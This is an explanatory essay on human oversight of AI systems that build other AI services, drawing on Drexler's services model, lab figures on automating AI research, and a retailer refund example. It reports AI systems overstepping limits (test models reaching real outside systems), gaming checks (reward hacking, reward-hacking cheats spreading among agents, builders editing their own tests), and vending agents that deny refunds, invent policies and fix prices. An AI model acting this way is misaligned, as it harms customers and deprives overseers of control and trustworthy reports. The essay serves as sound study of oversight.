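# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Build AI Services

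## How AI services come to build other AI services

Some AI systems build other AI systems. They write code, prepare training data, train components, run tests and deploy the finished system, while people set the aims of the work and check it at certain points. Engineers have long made software with other software, such as compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions. AI systems now do much of the design as well. The fullest theoretical account of this arrangement is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. Much of the report was a forecast at the time. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, were publishing figures on how much of their research and development was done by AI systems.

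A *service* is an AI system that performs a defined task for users or for other systems, such as translating a contract or flagging a suspicious payment. A *builder* is an AI system whose output is another AI service, or a component of one. That output is a *built service*. These terms describe roles, and one system can switch between them. A coding agent (a language model that can also edit files and run programs) acts as a builder when it produces a fraud detector, and as an ordinary service when it produces a payroll spreadsheet. Under Drexler's notion of a service, the one that translates the contract can be a single neural network or a dozen models that pass work to one another.

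Suppose an online retailer of household goods receives about 2,000 refund requests a day. The head of customer service wants to settle most of them within a minute, and asks the company's builder, a coding agent rented from an AI company, to build a service that does this. The builder picks a language model, writes its instructions, connects it to the order records and refund policy, trains a small fraud detector on past cases and writes tests. The service reads each request and pays it, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. Customers bear most of the consequences. Someone with a broken kettle and no receipt may lose forty pounds because of a rule that nobody at the company wrote down. Support staff handle the hard cases and angry calls, and the finance department pays for every false claim that gets through. Most of these people never deal with the builder or know that it exists.

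### From research to application

Drexler begins by describing AI systems as the product of three successive stages of work. Research produces components and methods, such as a network design or a training algorithm. Development combines these into a working system. Application puts the system to use, and people outside the laboratory get results only at this stage.

The refund service came about through research, development and application. Researchers worked out how to train large language models years before the retailer took any interest in them. The retailer's builder handles development, which involves choosing among existing models, connecting, training and testing. Application is the use of the finished service, such as when a customer gets a forty-pound refund. Information from application also feeds back into the earlier stages. Repeated complaints about refused refunds for kettles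 send the service back to development, and a failure that no known method can fix becomes a research problem.

An AI system that builds services comes out of the same chain of research, development and application. Researchers found methods for training language models to write code, and developers used those methods to make a coding agent, which writes software for whoever asks. When AI developers use the agent, its work feeds back into AI research and development. Drexler treats developing new services as one service among others, and agents in general as a class of products that provide services.

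If a builder is a product, then people specified, trained, tested and chose to release it, and people can replace it. They can therefore act on both how the builder is made and what it makes. A retailer is likely to give less attention to how the builder is made than it deserves. Suppose the coding agent has picked up a tendency to write tests that its own work will pass. That flaw will turn up in the refund service, and in the delivery planner and stock forecaster the agent builds next month, and three teams may each take it for a local mistake.

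Drexler also separates the process that develops a system from what the system does once it is running. The refund service has to be competent at refunds, but it does not have to be able to learn unrelated skills or retrain itself, because the capacity to produce new skills can stay in the development process. If the retailer needs a service that handles warranty claims in Polish, the builder can make one without any running system rewriting itself. On this view, general intelligence is a general ability to develop new capabilities, and a set of development services can have that ability together even if no single service has it.

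### Two pictures of recursive improvement

*Recursive improvement* means AI-made advances that speed up further AI advances, whether or not any single system changes itself. Writers on AI have long discussed the possibility that this process might accelerate out of control in an "intelligence explosion", and they usually pictured it happening inside one agent. In this picture, the agent examines its own program, finds a better design and installs it, which makes it capable of finding a still better one. Because the improvement happens within a single opaque system, outsiders see little of it and have no obvious moment to step in.

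Drexler's alternative spreads the process over many systems. One tool might search for better network designs while another writes faster code for the chips, and others produce training data or check the other tools' output for errors. A better data tool leads to better models. Some of those models go into the next version of the code-writing tool, which makes the next data tool easier to build. Each cycle produces a new version that someone can test before it replaces the old one, and no tool has to alter itself.

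He calls the result "asymptotically recursive": as tools take over more of the tasks in AI research and development, the process approaches full recursion. Some simple arithmetic shows why the last human tasks matter so much for speed. If a project once took 100 days, and tools reduce everything except 10 days of human work to almost nothing, the project takes about 10 days. If the human part falls to a single day, the project takes about one. (Drexler argues that this need not set safety against speed, since much oversight can take place outside the loop.)

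Drexler argues that recursive improvement requires competence at the tasks of AI research and development, not a self-improving agent. These tasks vary, as they do in other branches of engineering, and separate specialised tools can handle them. A mechanism that could find a better design for its own network could also find better designs for other networks, so an organisation that had one could apply it to everything it was developing. Ordinary research and development would speed up first. By the time anyone could build a powerful agent that rewrites itself, the development process would already be producing services of comparable ability, so the agent would add little. Drexler concludes that such agents become less useful as they become easier to build.

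This argument is about what is necessary and does not settle what people will choose to build. Drexler acknowledges this, warning that advanced AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop and could strengthen bad actors. He claims that the services model eases the problem of controlling such agents but does not solve it. The model is also partly a recommendation about how to develop AI, which companies can choose not to follow.

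As Drexler expected, improvement at the leading laboratories runs through a development process, with shared code, experiments, training runs and releases, but the tools are less varied than he expected. One family of general models now does a large part of the work at each company, and much of that work goes towards a *successor model*, meaning a new general model that an earlier one helped to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, a stage the company says it has not reached. Such a system would still produce a separate new model, as in Drexler's chain, but with nobody directing the work it would come close to the single agent of the older picture. The lack of variety also makes oversight harder. Drexler counted on competing systems to check one another, but copies of one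 model are likely to share blind spots.

### How much of the work AI now does

Until 2023, staff at Anthropic wrote code the way staff at any technology company did. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents that could edit whole files. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. As of May 2026, Claude, the company's family of models, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

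Writing code is only part of making an AI system, and the share of code an AI writes is little evidence of who decided what the code should do. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story on KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The larger share presumably includes the work that Claude led, since the two add up to more than 100%.

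"Leads" is used here as defined on a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The paper divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks. One group of tasks, for example, involves monitoring training runs and fixing problems as they appear. Each task is rated from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
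| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for a lookup or for polishing text, and the work goes on as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
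| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The retailer's builder would rate a 4 if the head of customer service described the refund service in two sentences, sent back one draft and approved the next. It would rate a 3 if an engineer chose the model, decided which cases should go to staff and fitted the parts together by hand. So a person still approves the output of a task that Claude "leads", at least on paper, but the scale does not measure how closely that person checks it. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. A task also counts as led only once it reaches a 4, so if many tasks were just below that line in March, a modest improvement could account for much of the jump from 1% to 26% in five months.

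OpenAI reports similar progress in different units. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Jungco, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 2026), and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents (Fortune, 2026). At Anthropic, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. That ratio covers the whole company, not only its researchers,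 so it does not show that Anthropic is ahead. These figures measure how much agents run but not how much of their output anyone kept.

### What AI does well, and what people still do

AI systems are strongest where someone else has set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

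Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

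Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found much weaker results when they asked agents for a new method. They tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one newly published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing on experiments. This result is lower than Anthropic's partly because a publishable method is harder to match than a week's work by two people. Even so, the comparison suggests that agents that are excellent at searching within a framework someone has given them are still weak at inventing a better method.

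People at these companies now mostly set the direction of the work. Anthropic's examples are choosing which problems to work on, deciding which results to believe and recognising when an approach will lead nowhere. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The human advantage in these judgements may be shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The increase is more informative than the percentages themselves, because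 the moments were chosen for the researcher's mistakes and the judge was also a Claude model.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that a rising share of AI-led tasks leads directly to runaway improvement. He argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating a process, and that automating a process is different from making faster progress. He points to software engineering, where many teams already have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, still need their engineers, and have yet to show clear gains for users. The comparison is limited because AI researchers can use their results to improve their own tools in a way that most software teams cannot. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports an outside estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

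Narayanan expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. At the retailer, that work would include noticing that "settle most requests within a minute" doesn't address the customer with the broken kettle, and deciding what the company owes her before the builder decides by default.

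## Where people stand in the development loop

The retailer's builder works in a loop. It proposes a change to the refund service, writes it, runs the tests and starts on the next change. Before it starts, someone at the company has to decide whether the builder should stop for a person on every pass or keep going while people set its direction and watch its work.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

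Drexler divides human involvement in AI development into participation, guidance and monitoring. *Participation* is human action inside the loop that the next step has to wait for. For example, an engineer reads the builder's new fraud rule, and the builder waits until she has finished. *Guidance* means setting objectives for development and judging its results. The head of customer service gives guidance by asking for most requests to be settled within a minute, then looking at the outcomes a month later and asking for fewer refusals. *Monitoring* means watching development to step in when something looks unsafe. For example, a security engineer gets an alert whenever the builder opens customers' payment records.

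Many writers on oversight use different terms. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These match participation, monitoring and guidance fairly well. But people often apply them to a running system that decides cases, whereas Drexler describes the process that builds the system. The difference matters at the retailer, where staff could approve every refund by hand while the builder rewrites the service overnight and nobody reads the changes.

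"Human in the loop" also covers several jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise the act, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Someone at the retailer who clicks "approve" may be doing all three jobs but think of them as one.

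### Drexler's argument that oversight need not slow research

People are slow, so competition might lead AI developers to remove them from the development process, which might make it less safe. Drexler answers this worry with the following argument.

1. Basic AI research produces algorithms, network designs, training methods and development tools. It is a different activity from application development, which produces services for users.
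2. Recursive improvement takes place in basic research, because the products of that research are also its tools. Application developers take the products away and build with them outside the loop.
3. The research loop therefore need not have direct effects on the world. The risks that worry people mostly come from applications.
4. Participation takes place inside the research loop and can delay it.
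5. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop. People guide research by scoring its outputs and steering resources towards useful work. They monitor it by observing flows of information, the use of resources and what the finished components can do.

He concludes that developers could take people out of the individual steps of basic research, let it run as fast as the tools allow, and still keep the human roles that safety may depend on.

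The conclusion is only about what is possible, so a company could still drop human participation for speed and then neglect guidance and monitoring as well. Drexler also leaves open what the monitors should look for and how they should intervene, and expects experience and safety research to settle these questions.

Drexler excludes applications from this argument. He expects many of them to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement, and he counts that oversight as part of the product's value, because designing a product includes finding out what people want. The refund service is an application, so Drexler's argument doesn't support a retailer that lets its builder run without anyone reading its work.

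Some scientists want people to stay inside the research loop too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of AI scientists, which called for AI systems to be unable to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people expressly agree and help. People would then have to take part in each improvement, whereas Drexler thinks research is where they can most safely step back. The disagreement depends largely on whether developers can keep research isolated from the outside world.

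### What the speed costs

Suppose the builder runs day and night, each build cycle takes 2 hours and produces one change, and a proper human review takes 6 hours. If the builder waits for a review in every cycle, each cycle takes 8 hours and the company gets 3 changes a day instead of 12.

Now suppose people review the work after every twelfth change while the builder carries on. Output stays at 12 changes a day, but unreviewed work builds up. The builder finishes the twelfth change at hour 24 and makes 3 more before the reviewers give their verdict at hour 30. By then there are 15 changes, and if the first was faulty, the other 14 may rest on it. The number of unreviewed changes climbs back to 15 before every later verdict.

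Some of the speed also comes from reviewing each change less closely. Six hours of review spread over 12 changes is half an hour each, while the slower arrangement gave each change the full six hours. A company can have both full reviews and full speed if it pays for enough reviewers.

| Arrangement | Changes a day | Reviewing hours a day | Changes built by the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder waits for a review of each change | 3 | 18 | 1 |
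| One review after every twelfth change, while building continues | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| A full review of every change, while building continues | 12 | 72 | 4 |

The last arrangement keeps three reviewers busy at every hour of the day and still leaves a few changes exposed. The number of changes built by the time the first verdict arrives is the batch size plus the review time divided by the cycle time, here 12 + 6/2 = 15. A faster builder therefore increases exposure even if the review schedule stays the same. With a ten-minute cycle, the number would be 48.

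A faster builder also makes participation look worse, because the human steps increasingly limit the overall speed. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies it to human overseers. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. In the build example, the person accounts for three quarters of the delay, so even an instant builder would raise output only from 3 changes a day to 4. Removing the wait for the person would raise output to 12 changes a day with the company's existing builder. Human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

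Late review can still be worthwhile. If the first change in a batch of 15 is faulty and the company discards the whole batch, it loses 30 hours of machine work. The slower arrangement would have finished fewer than four changes in that time. The fast arrangement can therefore lose quite a few batches this way and still finish more changes overall, provided that discarding the work undoes its effects.

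### Keeping research apart from the world

Drexler's separation between research and applications was clearer in 2019, when basic research might produce a better training algorithm, which does nothing until somebody builds with it. General models are now both used to build AI systems and released as products, which blurs the separation. An agent in a research loop also runs programs on real computers, so it can affect the world long before anyone releases it.

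Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real outside systems that year. This is consistent with Drexler's claim, which was only that research *need not* touch the world. A properly sealed test would have contained the models, and these were cybersecurity tests with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. But the separation has to be engineered, and Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Someone who wants to take people out of the research loop on Drexler's grounds has to show first that the research is securely isolated from the outside world.

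The same events exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards, when a company can learn what happened but can no longer stop it. Its search for incidents covered 141,000 records and missed one incident, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and the company later widened the search to 481 million.

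Monitoring can slow development, so the claim that it does not also needs amending. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff saw that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April the company imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and during the freeze they flagged faults in more than a tenth of those in use. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

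Watching slows development by almost nothing. Acting on what one sees slows it more, but still far less than participation does. Even if the April freeze had halted all development, which it did not, it would have taken about a twelfth of the year, whereas waiting for reviews in the build example reduced output by three quarters. The delays from acting are concentrated in longer pauses, though, and a company racing a competitor may find a month's delay harder to accept than a small one every day.

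Anthropic's fix for its tests doesn't fit neatly into Drexler's distinction between inside and outside the loop. Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. If it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This check is inside the loop and every step has to pass it, but ordinary work can continue without a human acting, which matters more for speed than where the check is.

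### Faults that spread before anyone reads them

A fault may spread among agents that read one another's work. The build example, which counted exposure in changes, treated a fault as staying where the builder put it until someone found it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to fit the faulty test.

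When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same model into teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

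The most informative experiments on late review left the cheat visible after it was rejected. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats did better, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that honest code failed.

Reversing a decision in the log is therefore not enough. The retailer would do better to put the faulty code where the builder can't see it and start again with fresh agents. Vaid's results give this some support. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, not far above the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Early warnings also helped.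 When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one broken test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work. In the networks, all the agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Such reports are useful only if someone reads them before the next dozen cycles have run.

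### General agents or separate services

Drexler argues for guidance and monitoring on the assumption that AI development will consist of many bounded services, with visible connections between them where people can inspect the work and intervene. Several critics have argued that the market will favor a different structure.

Branwen's essay is about "tool AIs", which only give information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. He argues that users want the job done and will pay for systems that do it. Agents should also become more capable, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always hold back and merely report, so in principle it can match any tool. (Branwen grants that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.)

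He also doubts that the human approver adds much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This weakens the case for human participation more than the case for AI services, since a service in Drexler's sense may act on its own within its task. Chess also has a goal that nobody disputes. Where the goal is equally settled, as in spotting forged receipts, a person who checks each decision may well make the results worse. Deciding what a company owes a customer is different, because the person then supplies part of the goal.

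In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, argued that many complex tasks do not split into parts. To write his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how separate services for understanding, writing and safety research would share that impression. He thought developers who insist on parts and connections that people can understand would lose to those who let a system learn its own. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report the same year, made a similar point, noting that in deep learning a single network trained on a whole task has tended to beat a system of separately designed parts. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing, and general agents to overtake them at most tasks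 later.

Ngo also expected strong pressure to remove people. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the firm has no reason to keep one, and it may end up as a single system told to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, but his report had argued that it was unlikely, at least for the largest decisions. People will hand over control in trading or missile defence, where seconds count. Strategy allows more time, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person several excellent options to choose from, quickly if need be. Senior people would therefore gain little by giving up authority, and he expected them to refuse.

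That is plausible for people who hold power and want to keep it, but less so for people lower down, such as a manager who approves 200 changes a week and may be glad to stop. In a discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai pointed out that removing people from the loop might take little work. Someone in a hurry could strip out the part of a planning service that makes its plans readable to people, and have the service write plans for other machines to execute directly.

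Looking back at the dispute in 2023, Drexler thought his general account of AI development had held up quite well. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and large language models, a single general technology, were now providing translation, coding, medical answers and much else. He granted that general agents seemed easier to build than he had supposed and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent was more valuable than a set of task-focused ones. In his view, generality even helps developers build task-focused agents, since they can adapt one general model to many narrow roles.

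The retailer's builder fits that reply because it is a general model in a bounded role, and people can still inspect the instructions, file access and permitted actions that set the role's limits. Ngo and Shah were nonetheless right that general systems would outperform specialised ones at a wide range of work, and this weakens those limits. A translation network cannot issue refunds even if someone permits it to. One line in a permissions file may be all that keeps a general model in its role, and the builder may be able to edit that file.

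### Choosing for the refund service

The case for participation is stronger at the retailer than at a leading AI laboratory. The retailer does not need 12 new versions of its refund rules a day, so waiting does it little harm, and mistakes hurt its customers. Suppose the builder puts each change live as soon as the tests pass, and the first change in a batch refuses refunds to anyone without a receipt. The rule runs from hour 2 until the verdict at hour 30, which covers about 2,300 requests at 2,000 a day. If one customer in fifty has no receipt, about 47 people are refused refunds before anybody at the company reads the rule.

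The company can avoid most of this by separating building from release. The builder can run its 12 cycles a day on copies of old requests while the live service stays as it is, and a change goes live only after someone has read it. If the reviewer's verdict comes late, it wastes machine time but harms nobody. This is a small-scale version of Drexler's separation of research from the world, and it also depends on isolation, so the builder must have no way to reach the live service itself.

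Monitoring suits dangers that a person reading code could easily miss, such as a sudden jump in refusals or a builder that edits the tests meant to check it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Refund requests, for example, will jump in the week after Christmas even when nothing is wrong. Someone also has to have the authority to switch the service off at any hour.

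The paper recommends combining the modes according to the stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or for vulnerable people. At the retailer, staff might decide every claim over 200 pounds and every claim from a customer who mentions hardship, while the service settles the rest. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) widely expected people to start in the loop and move to watching as confidence grew. The retailer could do the same with its builder, using the engineer's corrections to decide when. If she altered nine of the first forty changes, it is too early to stop reading them. A run of two hundred changes with no alterations means either that the builder has improved or that she has stopped paying attention.

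Guidance is the mode that takes the least effort, and the retailer has to provide it because only the retailer can say what the service is for. But a small piece of guidance can do a lot of damage. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their instructions left that sentence out and the shared record was empty. People giving guidance also rely on totals, which show harm to individuals late or not at all. The head of customer service may read in the month's report that the service settled 94% of requests within a minute, a figure that includes the customer with the broken kettle, who was refused in nine seconds.

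## Turning human goals into instructions for the builder

The head of customer service asked for a service that settles most refund requests within a minute. The builder could start from that sentence alone, but it would have to guess what counts as settling a request, how much it may spend and whether it may change the refund policy. A *brief* is a written description of the task that covers these points before the work begins.

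A more capable builder would guess better about some of them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has an objective test, as in mathematics, but it does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. The company adds that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable and act more on their own. The retailer's builder can work out how to find an order quickly, but the retailer has to decide whether to give a customer without a receipt the benefit of the doubt.

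### What goes into a brief

Drexler notes that developers normally bound a task by its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Instructions for the builder also need a measure of success, because the builder will try many designs and keep whichever scores best.

The *purpose* is what the work is for and whom it should benefit. The *scope of action* is what the system may and may not do, and its *resources* are the money, time, computing power and data it may use. *Side effects* are changes beyond the purpose, such as extra work for support staff, and the company must decide how much of them to tolerate. The *measure of success* is the evidence the company will use to judge the result.

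All of this applies to both the builder and the service it builds, which need different access. The refund service has to pay customers, but the builder doesn't need to. The builder may need a year of old requests, while the service needs only the current request and the matching order. A retailer that writes one set of limits for both will probably give each of them access it doesn't need.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, sets out a similar scheme for agents in general. An agent and its user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model replies with the dates, the area for the hotel, a spending limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24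 hours, and asks for corrections.

OpenAI wants these agreements in a partly fixed format, with fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, which makes them easier to enforce and audit. Every agreement includes a time at which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. An agent may not create further agents or modify itself without explicit permission, and any agents it does create must work under the same limits. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern these rules.)

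OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. The retailer should therefore set the limits in the builder's permissions and spending account as well as in its instructions. But if the limits are so tight that an agent has to ask about every trivial step, its user may start approving everything out of habit.

### A bad brief and a better one

Suppose the head of customer service writes "minimise complaints" in the brief. Complaints will fall if the service treats customers better, but they will also fall if it pays every claim, which would cost 80,000 pounds a day at 2,000 requests averaging 40 pounds each. If the finance department has capped refunds, the builder can still reduce complaints by moving the complaint form to a page that few people find, or by having the service describe every refusal as final. The customer with the broken kettle is refused,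 looks for somewhere to complain and gives up, so her case counts as handled well by the only measure in the brief.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to one-line goals in this way. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes experiments by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. They instructed 20 commercial models to maximise profit while running a simulated vending machine business for a year. The instructions neither told the agents to cut corners nor prohibited it. Agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and agreed with competitors to fix prices.

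The problem persisted in a newer model. In a later run of the simulation, Claude Opus 5 earned a record average final balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. No real customer lost money in these simulations, and the agents were running a business, not building a service for one. A builder with the same instructions could do more damage because it could write the invented policy into a service that applies it to everyone.

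The Harvard experiments also show how a limit on resources can change a system's behaviour. The agents paid a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. A retailer that caps the computing spent on each request therefore has to specify what the service does at the cap, because refusing the request may otherwise be the cheapest option.

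A better brief for the refund service might look like this:

| Part | Limits on the builder | Limits on the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Produce a service that meets the conditions in the next column | Promptly pay customers what the refund policy and the law entitle them to, and give everyone else a true reason |
| Scope of action | Write and test code on copies of old requests. No access to the live service, the refund policy, the complaint form or the final tests | Pay valid claims up to 200 pounds if it can find the order. Pass larger claims, untraceable orders and customers who mention hardship to staff. Never refuse only because there is no receipt |
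| Resources | 3,000 pounds of computing, two weeks, and a year of old requests with the names removed. Stop and report when the money or time runs out | 5 pence of computing per request. Pass the request to staff if it needs more |
| Permitted side effects | None outside the test system. Keep every earlier version so that staff can restore it | Up to 200 requests a day for staff. Any beyond that wait their turn, and the service does not refuse them to shorten the queue |
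| Measure of success | Results on 500 old requests that the builder has not seen | Speed, correct payments and correct refusals, with experienced staff deciding what was correct |

The brief leaves complaints out of the measure of success. The retailer should still count them as a warning sign, and the builder cannot change the form used to count them. The rule about keeping earlier versions follows OpenAI's advice that agents should prefer reversible steps. For example, if a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails, OpenAI wants the model to suggest archiving rather than deleting them.

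The company also has to combine its three measures without letting the builder sacrifice one for the others. Suppose each measure runs from 0, for no improvement on the present service, to 1, for a perfect result. One design scores 0.9 for speed, 0.6 for correct payments and 0 for correct refusals. Another scores 0.5 on all three. Both have an ordinary average of 0.5. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is 0 for the first design and 0.5 for the second. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used the geometric mean for this reason when it set agents to correct faults in AI models. It also rejected any correction that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

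Even a brief this long doesn't cover every case, such as a kettle that was a gift. Drexler suggests that a model trained to predict human approval could supply sensible defaults for cases like this.

### From conversation to tested design

Few people could write the better brief in one sitting. Drexler describes a design system that produces one in steps. A conversational level turns what people say, along with their sketches and references to earlier designs, into an informal description of what they want. Another level turns that description into a technical specification, going back and forth with people to refine the objectives and constraints. At the core, the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification.

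The levels suggest a way to divide the work of confirmation, though Drexler does not say who should confirm what. Suppose the head of customer service tells the builder in conversation that she wants most requests settled within a minute. The builder asks who now waits too long and what should happen to doubtful claims. It then writes: "Customers who are plainly owed money get it at once, and a member of staff looks at the rest." She can confirm this herself because it is in ordinary language and about things she knows. Above all, she should check whether it leaves out any group of customers.

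The specification is harder to confirm. The builder might write that at least 80% of requests must receive a final decision within 60 seconds. A refusal after nine seconds meets this target just as well as a payment does, even though the target looks like a more precise version of what she asked for. She is more likely to notice this problem in actual cases than in the wording. The builder could apply the specification to 50 old requests, including some unusual ones, and show her each decision. She would mark the decisions she would have made differently, and the builder would revise the specification until she had no more objections. An engineer would separately confirm the parts she cannot judge, such as which records the service can open.

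The builder may then generate and test hundreds of designs, too many for people to check one by one. They can instead confirm the scoring before the search starts and choose among the best few designs when it ends. Sometimes no design will pass because the requirements conflict. For example, it may be impossible to settle 80% of requests within a minute while sending every doubtful claim to staff. The builder should then take the conflict back to the head of customer service and must not quietly relax either requirement. OpenAI has the same rule for an agent that cannot finish a task within its agreed limits.

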